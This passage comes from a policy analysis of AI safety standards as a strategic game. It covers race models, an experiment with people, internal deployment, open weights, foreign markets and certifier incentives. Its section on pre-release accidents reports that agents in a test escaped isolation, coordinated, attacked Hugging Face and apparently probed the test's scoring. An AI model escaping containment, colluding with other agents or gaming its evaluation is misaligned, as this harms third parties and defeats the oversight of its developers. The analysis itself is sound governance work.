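or at full safety if the formula gives more than 1. Teams therefore take fewer precautions when they are more hostile, when there are more of them, and when μ is low, because skill then counts for little compared with cutting corners.

If all teams know each other's capabilities, the leader's safety level is its lead over the runner-up divided by h. A leader that is 0.2 ahead of a team it regards with maximum hostility (h = 1) chooses a safety level of 0.2 and so has an 80 percent chance of causing a disaster. With a lead of 1 or more, it would take every precaution.

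The paper's formulas give the following chances of disaster when μ = 1.

| Teams | Hostility (h) | Teams know no capabilities | Teams know only their own | Teams know all capabilities |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.5 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| 2 | 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 5 | 0.5 | 60% | 72% | 67% |
| 5 | 1 | 80% | 83% | 83% |

Ignorance of rivals' progress is always safest here. This is compatible with OpenAI's advice that developers should disclose their safety spending, because the two concern different information. Learning that a rival complies raises p, whereas learning that a rival is only slightly behind gives the leader a reason to hurry. A developer could therefore publish its safety work and keep its progress towards the next model secret, although Armstrong and colleagues point out that secrecy can make trust harder to build.

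The model has no regulator, but one is easy to add. With two teams, maximum hostility, μ = 1 and no information, each team chooses a safety level of 0.5. Each has a 50% chance of winning and, if it wins, a 50% chance that its system works, so its expected payoff is 0.25. If a regulator enforced a minimum safety level of 0.8, both teams would choose exactly 0.8. Their chances of winning would stay the same, but each team's expected payoff would rise to 0.4. Both teams would therefore benefit from the standard, although neither would choose that level on its own.

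The results depend on the race having one winner and one end point. In a perpetual race, losing one round hurts a developer much less than losing the whole race hurts a team in the model.

### When penalties help and when they do harm

Han, Pereira and colleagues (2019), in *To regulate or not*, studied how the length of a race changes the case for regulation. Developers work through a series of rounds, earning something in each, and the first to finish wins a large prize. Safe developers pay a cost and move at speed 1. Unsafe developers skip the cost and move at a faster speed, s, but risk a setback that wipes out their gains. The model represents regulation as a chance, in each round, that an unsafe developer is found out and earns nothing for that round.

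Han and colleagues simulated a population of 100 developers that tend to imitate whichever strategy is earning more, so the model does not assume perfect rationality. Some developers were always safe, some were always unsafe, and others started safe and then copied their opponent's last move.

When the race is short, the final prize is worth more than everything earned along the way, and the payoffs depend on only a few numbers. Let r be the probability that an always-unsafe developer suffers a setback, let s be 1.5, and let the whole prize be worth 1 per round to a developer moving at the safe speed.

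- Two safe developers split the prize, so a = 0.5.
- A safe developer loses to an unsafe one, so b = 0.
- An unsafe developer facing a safe one takes the whole prize 1.5 times as fast, if it avoids a setback, so c = 1.5(1 − r).
- Two unsafe developers split the prize, so d = 0.75(1 − r).

Developers are collectively better off being safe when a > d, which requires r > 1 − 1/s, or 0.33 here. But imitation spreads safe behaviour only when r > 1 − 1/(3s), or 0.78. Above this point, a + b exceeds c + d, so the trust threshold is below 50 percent and a developer that gives its rival even odds of complying does better by complying too. The worked example reaches this point at an exclusion probability of about 0.23.

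This leaves three ranges of risk, which the paper names the innovation, dilemma and compliance zones.

| Setback risk at s = 1.5 | Best for developers together | What imitation produces | Effect of enforcing safety |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below 0.33 (innovation) | Unsafe | Unsafe | Lowers their average payoff |
| 0.33 to 0.78 (dilemma) | Safe | Unsafe | Raises their average payoff |
| Above 0.78 (compliance) | Safe | Safe | None |

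At a setback risk of 0.2, two unsafe developers get 0.6 each and two safe ones get 0.5 each, so a regulator that forces them to be safe lowers each one's payoff by 0.1. This is the paper's case against regulating a race without knowing how risky it is, but it counts only payoffs to the developers. An extension in which setbacks also hurt other participants in the race produces the same zones. However, enforcing safety would be worthwhile if each unsafe developer also caused the public an expected harm of more than 0.1, which is a small amount compared with the prize.

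The penalty in the model is much weaker than a ban on sale. It removes one round's earnings, whereas a pre-market standard would take away the prize for winning the race. In one set of simulations, a short race lasted 100 rounds, developers shared 4 in each round, and the prize was 10,000, or 100 per round. An unsafe developer had a 50 percent chance of being found out in every round. At a setback risk of 0.6, unsafe behaviour still took over because the penalty left the prize untouched. Neither threshold includes the chance of detection.

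Detection has more effect in a long race, where earnings in each round matter more than a distant prize. In simulations with a million rounds, few developers stayed unsafe if either detection or setbacks were likely enough. But in part of this range, Han and colleagues found that developers were sometimes more careful than was best for their own average payoff, and that encouraging them to take risks would have raised it.

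### Standards as a mutual commitment

A developer is affected by the safety work of companies that adapt its model, as well as that of its rivals. A general-purpose model often passes to a specialist company, which adapts it for medicine, law or some other use. Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari (2025), in *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation*, modelled what happens when a regulator sets a minimum safety level for the developer, the specialist or both.

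In the simplest version, the model maker brings the system to safety level x. The specialist then brings it to a final level y, which cannot be lower than x. Revenue rises with y, each company's costs rise with the square of what it adds, and either can walk away, in which case neither earns anything. If they split revenue equally and every cost and revenue coefficient is 1, their payoffs are:

- model maker: y/2 − x²
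- specialist: y/2 − (y − x)²

With no regulation, each adds 0.25. The final safety level is 0.5 and each company earns 0.1875.

Suppose the regulator now requires the specialist alone to reach a final safety level of 0.49. The product already exceeds that level, but the requirement makes it less safe. The model maker knows that the specialist must reach 0.49 in any case, so it does no safety work and saves the cost. The specialist does all the work and barely breaks even.

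| Required of model maker | Required of specialist | Final safety | Model maker earns | Specialist earns |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | Nothing | 0.50 | 0.1875 | 0.1875 |
| Nothing | 0.49 | 0.49 | 0.245 | 0.005 |
| Nothing | 1 | 1 | 0.41 | 0 |
| 0.5 | 1 | 1 | 0.25 | 0.25 |

A requirement of 0.49 lowers final safety only slightly, but at these payoffs any requirement between 0.375 and 0.5 lowers it, and one of 0.38 lowers it by almost a quarter. In the paper, the two companies bargain over the revenue share instead of fixing it at half. Laufer and colleagues prove that some weak requirement on the specialist alone will backfire however the companies divide the revenue, unless one of them takes all of it. They also prove that a requirement at or above the unregulated level cannot backfire in this way. In the third row, a strict rule on the specialist raises safety, but the model maker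 gets all the benefit.

Requirements on both companies double the safety level and leave both richer. The companies could not achieve this with a promise. Suppose the model maker kept its side and reached 0.5. The specialist would earn 0.25 by going on to 1 as agreed, but 0.3125 by stopping at 0.75, so it would stop. The model maker would foresee that this would leave it with only 0.125, less than with no agreement. The promise fails the matching test because the specialist can stop early, and a binding standard removes that option. The paper suggests that this may be why some companies ask for regulation.

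Both companies would gain only because revenue rises with safety. Where buyers cannot judge safety, the double requirement becomes a cost the companies must absorb. The model also assumes that penalties are strict enough to ensure full compliance. The model is better evidence about where to place a requirement than about whether companies will welcome it. For instance, a rule that covers only hospitals or banks that use AI may let the AI's developer do less.

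### People playing the race game

These models predict what developers would do if they calculated or imitated well. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, by Elias Fernández Domingos and The Anh Han, tested a similar race on real people. They recruited 471 participants online, and 340 completed the experiment. Each played a company racing against one other participant, and in each round both chose Safe or Unsafe at the same time. Participants received £2 plus a bonus of up to £5 that depended on these choices.

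Choosing Safe moved a player forward 1 step, and choosing Unsafe moved them 1.5. Unsafe also paid more each round, 2.4 instead of 1 against a Safe opponent and 2 instead of 0.6 against an Unsafe one. A race lasted at least five rounds, after which each round had a 20 percent chance of being the last. The player in front at the end won 100, or both won 50 if they tied. A winner could then suffer a setback and lose everything. The chance of a setback rose with the share of rounds in which the player had chosen Unsafe, to a maximum of 10, 60 or 90 percent depending on the group.

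The two tests give a rough prediction. Suppose a race lasts nine rounds, its expected length, and each player chooses once for the whole race.

| Maximum setback risk | a | b | c | d | Trust threshold | Unsafe choices from round 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 59 | 5.4 | 109.4 | 61.2 | None is high enough | 64% |
| 60% | 59 | 5.4 | 48.6 | 27.2 | 68% | 56% |
| 90% | 59 | 5.4 | 12.2 | 6.8 | 3% | 56% |

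Raising the maximum risk from 60 to 90 percent made no detectable difference to participants' choices, although it should have made Safe far more attractive and the researchers had predicted that it would. Participants' general willingness to gamble, measured in a separate task, did not predict their choices either. The 10 percent group did choose Unsafe more often, but the researchers added that group only after seeing the first results.

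One reason may be that players could switch between Safe and Unsafe from round to round. Against an opponent who always plays Safe, a single Unsafe move is enough to win and has a much higher expected payoff than many Unsafe moves. In a nine-round race with a maximum risk of 90 percent, one Unsafe move carries a 10 percent risk of a setback and has an expected payoff of about 99, compared with 59 for playing Safe throughout.

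In the simpler regressions, the odds that a participant chose Unsafe were about 2.3 times as high if the opponent had chosen it in the previous round. This fits the idea that expected compliance matters, but the researchers looked for the pattern only after their main predictions had failed. In their pre-specified analysis, the estimate is not quite significant at the usual 5% level (p = 0.057).

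The effect in the paper's title is weaker still. In the simplest regression that includes race position, players who were ahead were, if anything, slightly more likely to choose Unsafe. Falling behind is associated with Unsafe choices only when the analysis lets the effect of position depend on both players' last moves. Even then, the association is statistically significant when the analysis includes first-round choices (p = 0.048) but not when it excludes them (p = 0.113). The researchers caution that none of these associations establishes causation. The experiment also had no regulator, so it doesn't show how players would respond to possible exclusion.

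### What invented payoffs leave out

Nobody has measured a, b, c or d for an AI developer. In the worked example, a stable standard requires an exclusion probability of 0.125 if the lead is worth 7 and 0.67 if it is worth 20, and no published figure shows which value is more realistic. The models are therefore more useful for predicting the direction of an effect than its size. A regulator can reasonably conclude from them that lower compliance costs make a standard easier to sustain, but not that catching one violator in eight will be enough.

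Real developers also differ in how much they value the lead. Suppose one values it at 7 and its rival values it at 20. With e at 0.3, the rival breaks the rule. The more cautious developer, knowing this, gets 1.8 from complying and 2.15 from not complying, so it breaks the rule too. With e at 0.4, the cautious developer complies (2.4 against 2), but its rival still does not. A standard is therefore stable only if the developer most tempted to break it complies, and an industry average could hide that developer.

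*Artificial Intelligence Development Races in Heterogeneous Settings* (2020) drops the assumption that every developer is equally placed, because companies vary widely in power and influence and each deals with some rivals more than others. It finds that these differences affect how the race turns out. It also finds, as Han and colleagues did in earlier work, that the best behaviour for the group depends on how long the race lasts.

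A company's safety staff, sales managers and investors may disagree about how much a lead over competitors is worth, and their relative influence can change, so the company is not a single player with fixed payoffs.

Treating compliance as a yes-or-no choice, as the two tests do, may be the most misleading simplification. A developer can run every required test but stop one early, or give the testers a week instead of a month. The single Unsafe move in the experiment shows that a small shortfall can bring most of the reward with little of the risk. Such a shortfall is also much harder for a rival or a regulator to see.

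## Ways a rival can gain without entering the regulated market

In the worked example, a developer that the regulator excludes ends up with −1, the money it spent on a system it cannot sell. That figure is right only if a developer has no way to gain from a system except by selling it in the regulated market. An excluded developer could still use the system for its own research, publish it for anyone to copy, or sell it in a country with weaker rules. A complying developer can then fall behind its rival even when the exclusion probability (e) is 1.

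### Using an untested model for research

Internal deployment is a developer's use of a model inside the company, before or without public release. A rule about release does not cover it. If the model is good at programming and running experiments, it can help its developer build the next model sooner, and the next model may pass every test.

Suppose each developer makes two models in turn, and the regulator keeps untested models off the market. The rival skips the safety work on its first model and uses it only for research. Its second model meets the standard, arrives early and takes half of the complying developer's sales. The complying developer gets 6 for its first model and 3 for its second. It would have got 12 if the rival had complied, so its exposure is 3. Without any rule, it would have got nothing for either model, and its exposure would have been 12.

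To get its head start, the rival forgoes 6 and spends 1 on the first model, so it must earn at least 7 more from the second than it would have earned by complying. It would be cheaper to use the first model internally for a few months, then do the safety work and sell it. A release rule allows this, so a developer can get much of the head start without breaking the rule.

Anthropic already does much of its research with models that customers cannot buy. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that the models behind the company's recent acceleration were unreleased and finished training between July and October 2026.

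### How much AI speeds up AI research

Developers' own figures suggest a large and growing effect. In 2026, Anthropic claimed that Claude had written 80 percent of the company's merged code (Salvaggio, *Confronting the Limits of Recursive Self-Improvement*, 2026). In September, it said that Claude "leads" about a quarter of the work of building its next models (Reuters, *Anthropic says Claude now leads a quarter of work building its next AI models*, 2026). That month, OpenAI said it had built an "automated research intern" able to do well-defined research tasks that would take a skilled person a few days. However, people had to intervene in more than half of the four-to-eight-hour tasks it completed successfully (Help Net Security, *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI*, 2026).

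None of these figures measures how much sooner the next model will arrive. A model can write most of the code while people decide which experiments are worth running. Anthropic also used its own models to estimate how much of the work Claude led.

The best outside estimate comes from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, spent eleven weeks examining Anthropic's internal data and interviewing its staff. It estimated that scores on Anthropic's index of benchmarks had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95 percent confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). Its broader estimate, which allows for more sources of error, was about 2 times, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3. METR attributed roughly 80 percent of the acceleration to AI and was confident that faster growth in training compute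 had not caused it.

By a rough calculation, if AI accounts for 80 percent of the increase in the pace of progress from 1 to 1.9, six months of AI assistance adds a little over four months of progress at the old pace. If it accounts for the same share of an increase to 1.3, it adds about six weeks. If American developers are as close together as Amodei says, even a gain near the bottom of the range could matter. But a rival would gain less than this from one untested model, because a complying developer can do research with the models it has already tested.

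Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) lists several of METR's doubts about its own estimate. The index measures tasks that are easy to check, so it may exaggerate the improvement, and progress in the comparison period may have been unusually slow. Staff estimated in informal polls that the newest model made them up to 12 times as productive, but METR treated this as very weak evidence. A programmer who writes code 12 times as fast may still wait a week for an experiment to finish.

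Outsiders cannot easily check the estimate either. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. In a statement carried by ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish replied that publishing the evidence would help other developers go faster. Salvaggio points out that the assessment appeared shortly before Anthropic sold shares to the public, when evidence of rapid progress was very valuable to the company.

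Public data show much less acceleration. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, reported in September 2026 that the best score on its capabilities index had risen by about 14 points a year since September 2024. thezvi agrees in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that released models alone leave room for doubt, and that the faster trend is clear only when Anthropic's internal models are included. *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (2026) also suggests that agents still lack research judgment. Kirgis and colleagues gave agents questions from two unpublished papers. The agents did all the engineering, but the researchers who wrote those papers rejected both results. METR also found that AI could not yet make the most important contributions to model training by itself.

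This evidence suggests that a rival could gain a lead of perhaps weeks or a few months by deploying AI internally, and that the possible lead is growing. It would become much larger with recursive self-improvement, in which an AI system designs its own successor without human help.

### Accidents that happen before release

Early use can also be dangerous in itself. In July 2026, OpenAI agents taking part in a cybersecurity test broke into Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. METR investigated and published *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* in August. About 1,200 agents that OpenAI had meant to isolate from one another exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 of them joined the attack. METR thought the agents were mainly trying to find out how the test was scored.

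The agents were still being tested, so a check made only at release would have come too late. A standard that requires more testing could even make such accidents more common, unless it also requires developers to contain the models they test.

Part of the harm from such an accident falls on other developers. According to Jefferson Public Radio's *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans* (2026), Governor Gavin Newsom ordered new safety proposals after several incidents in which OpenAI's and Anthropic's agents left their testing environments and attacked other organisations. Any law that follows will also bind companies whose agents never escaped. In the earlier example, this kind of harm is the 1 unit of exposure that remained after the regulator excluded the rival's product.

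### Rules that begin before release

A law can regulate internal use directly. SB 1047, a California bill that Governor Newsom vetoed in 2024, would have barred developers from using a covered model for anything other than training, evaluation or legal compliance if there was an unreasonable risk that it would cause critical harm. The bill applied the same test to release.

Since January 2026, California's current law, SB 53, has instead required large developers to send the state summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use of their models, normally every three months. The maximum civil penalty is $1 million per violation, according to National Law Review's *California Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act Establishes New Compliance Frameworks* (2026). The reports may reveal a dangerous use, but the developer does not need the state's permission to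 begin it.

In November 2026, California's Government Operations Agency recommended going much further, after consulting four outside experts and the state's emergency services office. *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (Governor of California, 2026) summarises the plan. The state would set minimum safety standards, and independent bodies would test models during training, development and deployment. Developers would also have to prepare verified ways to shut their models down.

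Two recommendations directly address the research advantage. Developers would report every quarter how they divide their computing power, including the share used by AI systems doing AI research, and the state could cap that share if it judged the risk unacceptable. In the two-model example, a cap that halved the rival's head start might reduce exposure from 3 to 1.5, even though the rival never releases its first model.

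The plan would also let the state stop a model in an emergency. UA.News' *California proposes emergency shutdowns of dangerous AI models* reports that officials would need compelling evidence of an imminent catastrophe or a serious risk that people would lose control. A shutdown order would take effect at once, and the developer could challenge it in court. Developers would have to report critical incidents within 48 hours instead of 15 days, according to CalMatters' *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases*.

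Enforcing the cap would be difficult. A Swedish inspector can buy a torch and test it, but a regulator cannot buy a model that a company uses internally. Regulators would depend on company records, outside evaluators and whistleblowers. In *California has a solid plan to stop rogue AI*, Wiblin supports the plan but warns that the law must define AI research so that companies cannot avoid the cap by relabelling their work. It is not obvious, for example, how a regulator should count a coding assistant that helps with both a customer's product and a training experiment. The Institute for Security and Technology (2026), discussing another regulatory proposal, observed that metrics for recursive self-improvement did not yet exist.

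The cap may also take effect late, or never. The recommendations are not law, and the legislature was not due to return until 7 December. Governor-elect Xavier Becerra welcomed the plan's standards, independent verification, incident reporting and shutdown power, but did not mention the cap. Wiblin notes that an ordinary law passed in 2027 would take effect only in January 2028. A law passed with a two-thirds majority could take effect immediately, while one passed by simple majority in a special session would take effect about three months after the session ended.

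Testing each new model can also miss risks that come from a developer's research as a whole. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) describes two statements that Anthropic made within a day of each other in November. In the first, the company said that its newest released model did not meet its safety policy's threshold for AI doubling the pace of progress. In the second, it said that the company had met the threshold, based on future models and its overall rate of progress. Outside review of such judgments is useful because companies can be too confident. An earlier review by METR (2026) concluded that Anthropic had not adequately supported its claim that catastrophic risk from automated research was very low.

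### Publishing the model

An open-weight model is one whose developer has published its parameters, so that anyone can copy and run it. A regulator can order the developer to take the files down and websites to stop hosting them, but it cannot recall copies that people have already saved.

Acting before release is much more important when a developer publishes a model's weights. Suppose a regulator stops half of all non-compliant systems before release and orders half of the rest withdrawn on their first day, before they have earned anything. If developers run the models on their own servers, e is 0.75 and exposure in the worked example is 1.5. The first-day orders achieve little once the weights are published, so e falls to 0.5 and exposure rises to 3.

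A rival's revenue is also a poor measure of the harm to a complying developer, which loses the same customer whether the rival charges for its model or gives it away. A developer that gives its model away may want to attract researchers, sell other services or weaken a competitor rather than earn money from the model directly.

Open models trail closed ones by about four months, according to the most recent estimate, which comes from Yeni Şafak's summary of Anthropic's prospectus. The gap in test scores is still substantial. In September 2026, Claude Opus 5.5 led the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, which combines several tests, with 58 points. Xiaomi said its open model MiMo-V2.6-Pro scored 46.3, according to SiliconANGLE's *Xiaomi introduces Mimo-V2.6 series open-source AI model family* (2026). A gap in points does not convert directly into months, and an open model can match a closed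 one on tests before it does so in daily use.

Suppose, for illustration, that a complying developer would earn its 6 evenly over six months, but a free model takes all its customers after four, so it loses 2. Exposure includes only the part of that loss caused by the rival's failure to comply. If the free model could have passed the tests after a six-week delay, the developer would still have lost 0.5, so exposure is about 1.5. If the free model could never have passed, exposure is the full 2.

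The real figure is probably lower, because not every customer would switch. Running a very large model takes expensive hardware, so many customers rent access from a cloud company. A regulator can forbid that company from offering a non-compliant model. A bank may refuse to use an illegal model even if it could run one privately. The regulator has least influence over small companies and individuals who run the model on their own machines, and over users abroad.

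Theft can turn a closed model into an open one. Trager, Harack and colleagues (2023) warn in *International Governance of Civilian AI* that people might copy proprietary systems against their creators' wishes. A standard would reduce this risk if it required developers to protect unreleased models, but not if it only tested how the models behave.

### Selling in another country

A developer that cannot sell in California or the European Union may still sell in Brazil or India. How much this hurts a complying developer depends largely on how much of the world market the standard covers. Call this share m. If the complying developer loses every uncovered sale to a non-compliant rival, its payoff b is 6me, and its exposure is

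6 − 6me

| Share of the market covered (m) | Exposure at e = 0.5 | Exposure at e = 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 30% | 5.1 | 4.2 |
| 60% | 4.2 | 2.4 |
| 90% | 3.3 | 0.6 |

Perfect enforcement in 30 percent of the market leaves the complying developer more exposed than mediocre enforcement in 90 percent. The table leaves out the later effects of foreign sales, which give the rival money and experience for its next model.

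Governments face a game similar to the one between developers. A state may lower its standard because it fears that strict rules will hold back its companies while another state's companies advance, even if both states would prefer strict rules. Jefferson Public Radio reported that President Donald Trump remained committed to faster AI development because of competition from China.

Moving the company itself is harder. Wiblin argues that frontier developers could not move all their researchers out of California within months, and that California's laws can apply, within limits, to any company that does business there. But one likely legal challenge is that the state is regulating conduct beyond its borders.

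Some sales are exempt even inside the regulated market. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (2026) notes that the EU's AI Act does not cover systems sold exclusively for military, defence or national-security purposes, and that other jurisdictions have similar exemptions. Armed forces may apply strict rules of their own, but many of these are secret, so a complying developer cannot tell how much a rival gains by selling to the military.

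### Making market access depend on the exporter's government

Trager and colleagues propose dealing with foreign rivals through their governments. States would set up an International AI Organization to check whether each jurisdiction enforces agreed minimum standards for civilian AI. The organization would certify jurisdictions, while national regulators would continue to supervise individual companies.

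Participating states would then ban imports of goods whose supply chains include AI from an uncertified jurisdiction. A carmaker in a third country that had designed its cars with an uncertified model might be unable to export them to participating states, so it would have a reason to buy a certified model. The rival would therefore lose customers even in countries that had not adopted the standard. States could also refuse to export specialised AI chips and other inputs to uncertified jurisdictions, which would make it harder for a rival to build a frontier model for internal use.

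The proposal also addresses a familiar weakness of sanctions, that each state would rather leave the cost of imposing them to others. Under one option, a state could keep its certificate only if its laws included the trade restrictions. States would then have to act together to avoid enforcing the standard, which reverses the usual collective action problem.

Certifying jurisdictions puts pressure on governments as well as companies. A careful developer in an uncertified country would lose its export market just as a careless one would, which would give it a reason to lobby for better regulation at home. This is hard on the careful developer, especially if its government refuses to improve its regulation. The pressure is weak while few states take part, because a country without a certificate can still trade with most of the world.

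Aviation already works this way to some extent. The International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), a UN agency, audits how countries oversee their airlines. If the US Federal Aviation Administration finds that a country's oversight falls short of ICAO standards, it can bar that country's airlines from operating in the United States. The EU and China have related policies. National regulators therefore enforce international standards that ICAO cannot enforce itself.

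Unlike an aircraft, which has to land in a country to serve it, a model can serve foreign customers over the internet. Trager and colleagues acknowledge that certified and uncertified digital products can be difficult to tell apart, but say that techniques exist for marking digital assets and tracing their history. Those techniques work best when the seller cooperates, and a company that used an uncertified model to write a product's software has a strong incentive to remove the marks.

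No such organisation exists yet, and states would first have to agree on the minimum standards. They would also worry about their secrets leaking. Trager and colleagues would leave the inspection of companies to national regulators, partly because some states are thought to have used the International Atomic Energy Agency to acquire technology.

### What the Montreal Protocol did

The Montreal Protocol, a 1987 treaty to protect the ozone layer, is probably the best-known case of states using trade restrictions to bring other states into an agreement. It first limited chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), used in refrigerators and aerosols, and halons, used in fire extinguishers. Article 4 restricted trade with states that did not join.

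| Restriction on trade with non-parties | Start | Nearest equivalent for AI |
|---|---|---|
| No imports of CFCs and halons | 1990 | No purchases of access to an uncertified model |
| No exports of CFCs and halons | 1993 | No exports of AI chips |
| No imports of listed products containing them | 1993 | No imports of devices or software containing the model |
| No imports of products made with them but not containing them | Never adopted | No imports of goods designed with the model's help |

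A state outside the treaty could escape the restrictions if it reported its data and the parties found that it fully met the treaty's limits. As in the proposal for AI, access could depend on how a state regulated its industry, whether or not it had joined.

Every UN member state had joined the Montreal Protocol by 2009, and the parties have phased out nearly all production and use of the chemicals it originally covered. The trade restrictions probably helped. Exporters of cars and refrigerators risked losing their main markets if their countries stayed out, and companies had much less to gain from moving a CFC factory to a country outside the treaty. South Korea, a large exporter of such goods, joined in 1992, shortly before the ban on products took effect.

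It is hard to tell how much the restrictions helped, because other things changed at the same time. Chemical companies developed substitutes, rich countries paid many of the conversion costs of poorer ones through a special fund, and developing countries had extra time to comply. So many states joined that the parties rarely had to use the restrictions against a major economy, which could mean either that the threat worked or that it wasn't needed. A study cited by Trager and colleagues found that international treaties with a trade component were much more likely to achieve their intended effects, but states may attach trade terms mainly to treaties they already mean to enforce.

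The fourth row of the table is the most difficult case for AI. Electronics makers used CFCs to clean circuit boards, but the finished boards contained no trace that a customs officer could find. The parties to the ozone treaty considered banning such products and decided in 1993 that a ban was not feasible. A car designed with an uncertified model presents the same problem, because an inspector can't tell from the car which model helped design it. The import ban that Trager and colleagues propose covers such goods, so it depends on the kind of control that the treaty's parties decided was not feasible.

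Compliance with the treaty is also easier to monitor than compliance with AI safety standards. After 2012, scientists measuring the atmosphere noticed that emissions of one banned chemical, CFC-11, were rising again, and they traced a large part of the increase to eastern China. China's membership of the treaty had not guaranteed that every factory complied, but scientists could detect the breach in air samples taken hundreds of kilometres away. Regulators have no equivalent way to monitor a model running inside a data centre.

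The comparison with CFCs works better for chips than for models. AI chips are physical objects, and only a few companies can make the most advanced ones, much as a few companies made most of the world's CFCs. Even so, people smuggled large amounts of CFCs during the 1990s, and a chip is easier to hide than a cylinder of gas. An export ban also doesn't affect chips that a country already has.

CFCs were also easier to give up than a lead in AI, because a company that switched to a substitute could still sell a working refrigerator. A government that expects a lead in AI to bring military or economic dominance may accept losing some export markets to keep that lead, just as a developer that values the lead at 20 will break a rule that deters a developer that values it at 7.

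### Whether a large market's rules spread

A treaty may be unnecessary if companies follow the rules of one large market everywhere. The legal scholar Anu Bradford named this the Brussels effect, after the EU's influence on companies and governments elsewhere. Companies may find it cheaper to make one version of a product than two, and other governments may copy a law that already seems to work. Trager and colleagues give the EU's data protection law of 2016 as the clearest example. They say that Apple, Facebook, Google and Microsoft adopted EU privacy policy to keep access to the European market, and that the law influenced companies or governments in at least 120 countries.

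California's AI law, SB 53, has spread in a similar way. Ziosi and colleagues (2026) say in *Trust but Verify* that it has already inspired similar frameworks in New York and Illinois. But both are American states, and SB 53 mostly requires disclosure. A government may hesitate longer before copying a rule that can keep a product off the market.

Technology companies have also behaved less uniformly than the privacy example suggests. In 2018, Facebook changed its terms so that about 1.5 billion users outside Europe no longer had a contract with its Irish subsidiary, which put them beyond the reach of the EU's new privacy law. In 2024, Apple held back several AI features from European users, and Meta withheld its new image-reading models from companies based in the EU. Both companies blamed European regulation. Software companies can separate markets cheaply because they can offer different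 features in different countries without building a second factory.

A developer can release a model elsewhere while it is still being tested for a strict market, then enter that market when the model passes. This weakens the case for expecting a Brussels effect from safety testing, even though a model tested for one market can be sold in all of them. If testing takes three months, the developer loses three months of sales in the strict market and none elsewhere. A rival that waits for the results before selling anywhere enters the other markets three months later.

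## Who certifies, and what a certificate proves

Certification is a finding, by someone entitled to make it, that a system or its developer meets a standard. A developer that keeps a model off the market until someone else judges that it has passed a test gives up sales in the meantime. If a rival can obtain the same pass without doing the safety work, the wait costs the developer money without protecting anyone.

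### What certification adds to the game

Certification makes compliance visible. A developer that sees its rival repeatedly earn certificates has more reason to trust the rival, so p rises. Certification also gives a regulator simple grounds for exclusion, because an official who cannot judge a model's safety can still check whether it has a certificate.

Both benefits shrink if the certifier passes systems that do not meet the standard. Suppose a developer thinks its rival has a 50 percent chance of complying, and then learns that the rival has a certificate. If the certifier passes only compliant systems, the developer can now be sure that the rival complied. If the certifier also passes half of the non-compliant ones, the developer can be only 67 percent sure, because out of 100 such rivals, 75 would get certificates and only 50 of those would have complied.

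False passes weaken exclusion in the same way. Suppose the regulator blocks every model that has no certificate. A developer that skips the safety work then reaches the market whenever the certifier wrongly passes its model, so the exclusion probability, e, is one minus the false-pass rate. The last column of the table gives exposure in the worked example, calculated as 6 − 6e.

| False-pass rate | Chance that a certified rival complies | e | Exposure |
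|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 100% | 1 | 0 |
| 20% | 83% | 0.8 | 1.2 |
| 50% | 67% | 0.5 | 3 |
| 90% | 53% | 0.1 | 5.4 |

At a false-pass rate of 90 percent, e is below the 0.125 needed for a stable standard. Neither developer complies, even though every model on sale has a certificate.

A developer's certificate usually arrives after its competitors have decided how much safety work to do on their current models, so it affects trust mainly in the next round. In the repeated game, reliable certification would make compliance worthwhile even for developers that care fairly little about their next release, because rivals would notice nearly every breach.

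### The certifier's own choice

When a client's model does not meet the standard, a private certifier can examine it thoroughly and fail it, or look briefly and pass it. The fee for the job is the same either way, but the client is more likely to come back if the model passes.

In an invented example, a client that stays with a certifier is worth 10 in future fees. A client that passes has a 90 percent chance of returning, and one that fails has a 30 percent chance. A thorough examination costs 1 more than a brief one. If the government catches the certifier passing a bad model, the certifier loses its licence and all its future fees.

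A certifier with five clients expects 40 from the other four. An honest report leaves it with 40 + 3 − 1 = 42. A lenient one leaves it with 40 + 9 = 49 if nobody finds out, and nothing otherwise. With a probability q of being caught, honesty pays when

42 ≥ 49(1 − q), which means q ≥ 0.14, approximately

The table gives the lowest such q for certifiers of different sizes. In the last column, a public body assigns the certifier, so the certifier has a 60 percent chance of seeing the client again, whatever it reports.

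| Number of clients | Developer chooses its certifier | Public body assigns the certifier |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 78% | 17% |
| 5 | 14% | 2% |
| 20 | 3.5% | 0.5% |

A certifier of frontier models would be near the top of this table, because only a handful of companies build them. The requirement is even higher if strictness drives away other clients. If failing one of five developers gave each of the other four a 10 percent chance of leaving, the required q would rise from 14 to 22 percent. Assigning certifiers to developers removes the worry about losing repeat business, but certifiers would still be tempted to save money by examining models less thoroughly, so somebody still has to check their work.

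Large certifiers aren't necessarily honest either. Enron, the American energy company that collapsed in 2001 after hiding its debts, paid its auditor, Arthur Andersen, about $52 million in 2000. That was less than 1 percent of Andersen's worldwide revenue, and the scandal destroyed the firm. By the arithmetic above, Andersen had good reason to be strict, but the partners who handled the account and wrote the reports depended on Enron far more than the firm as a whole did.

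Self-certification is the extreme case of a certifier depending on its client, since the developer is both. Swedish inspectors found self-applied CE marks on most of the electronics that broke the limits.

### Environmental auditors in Gujarat

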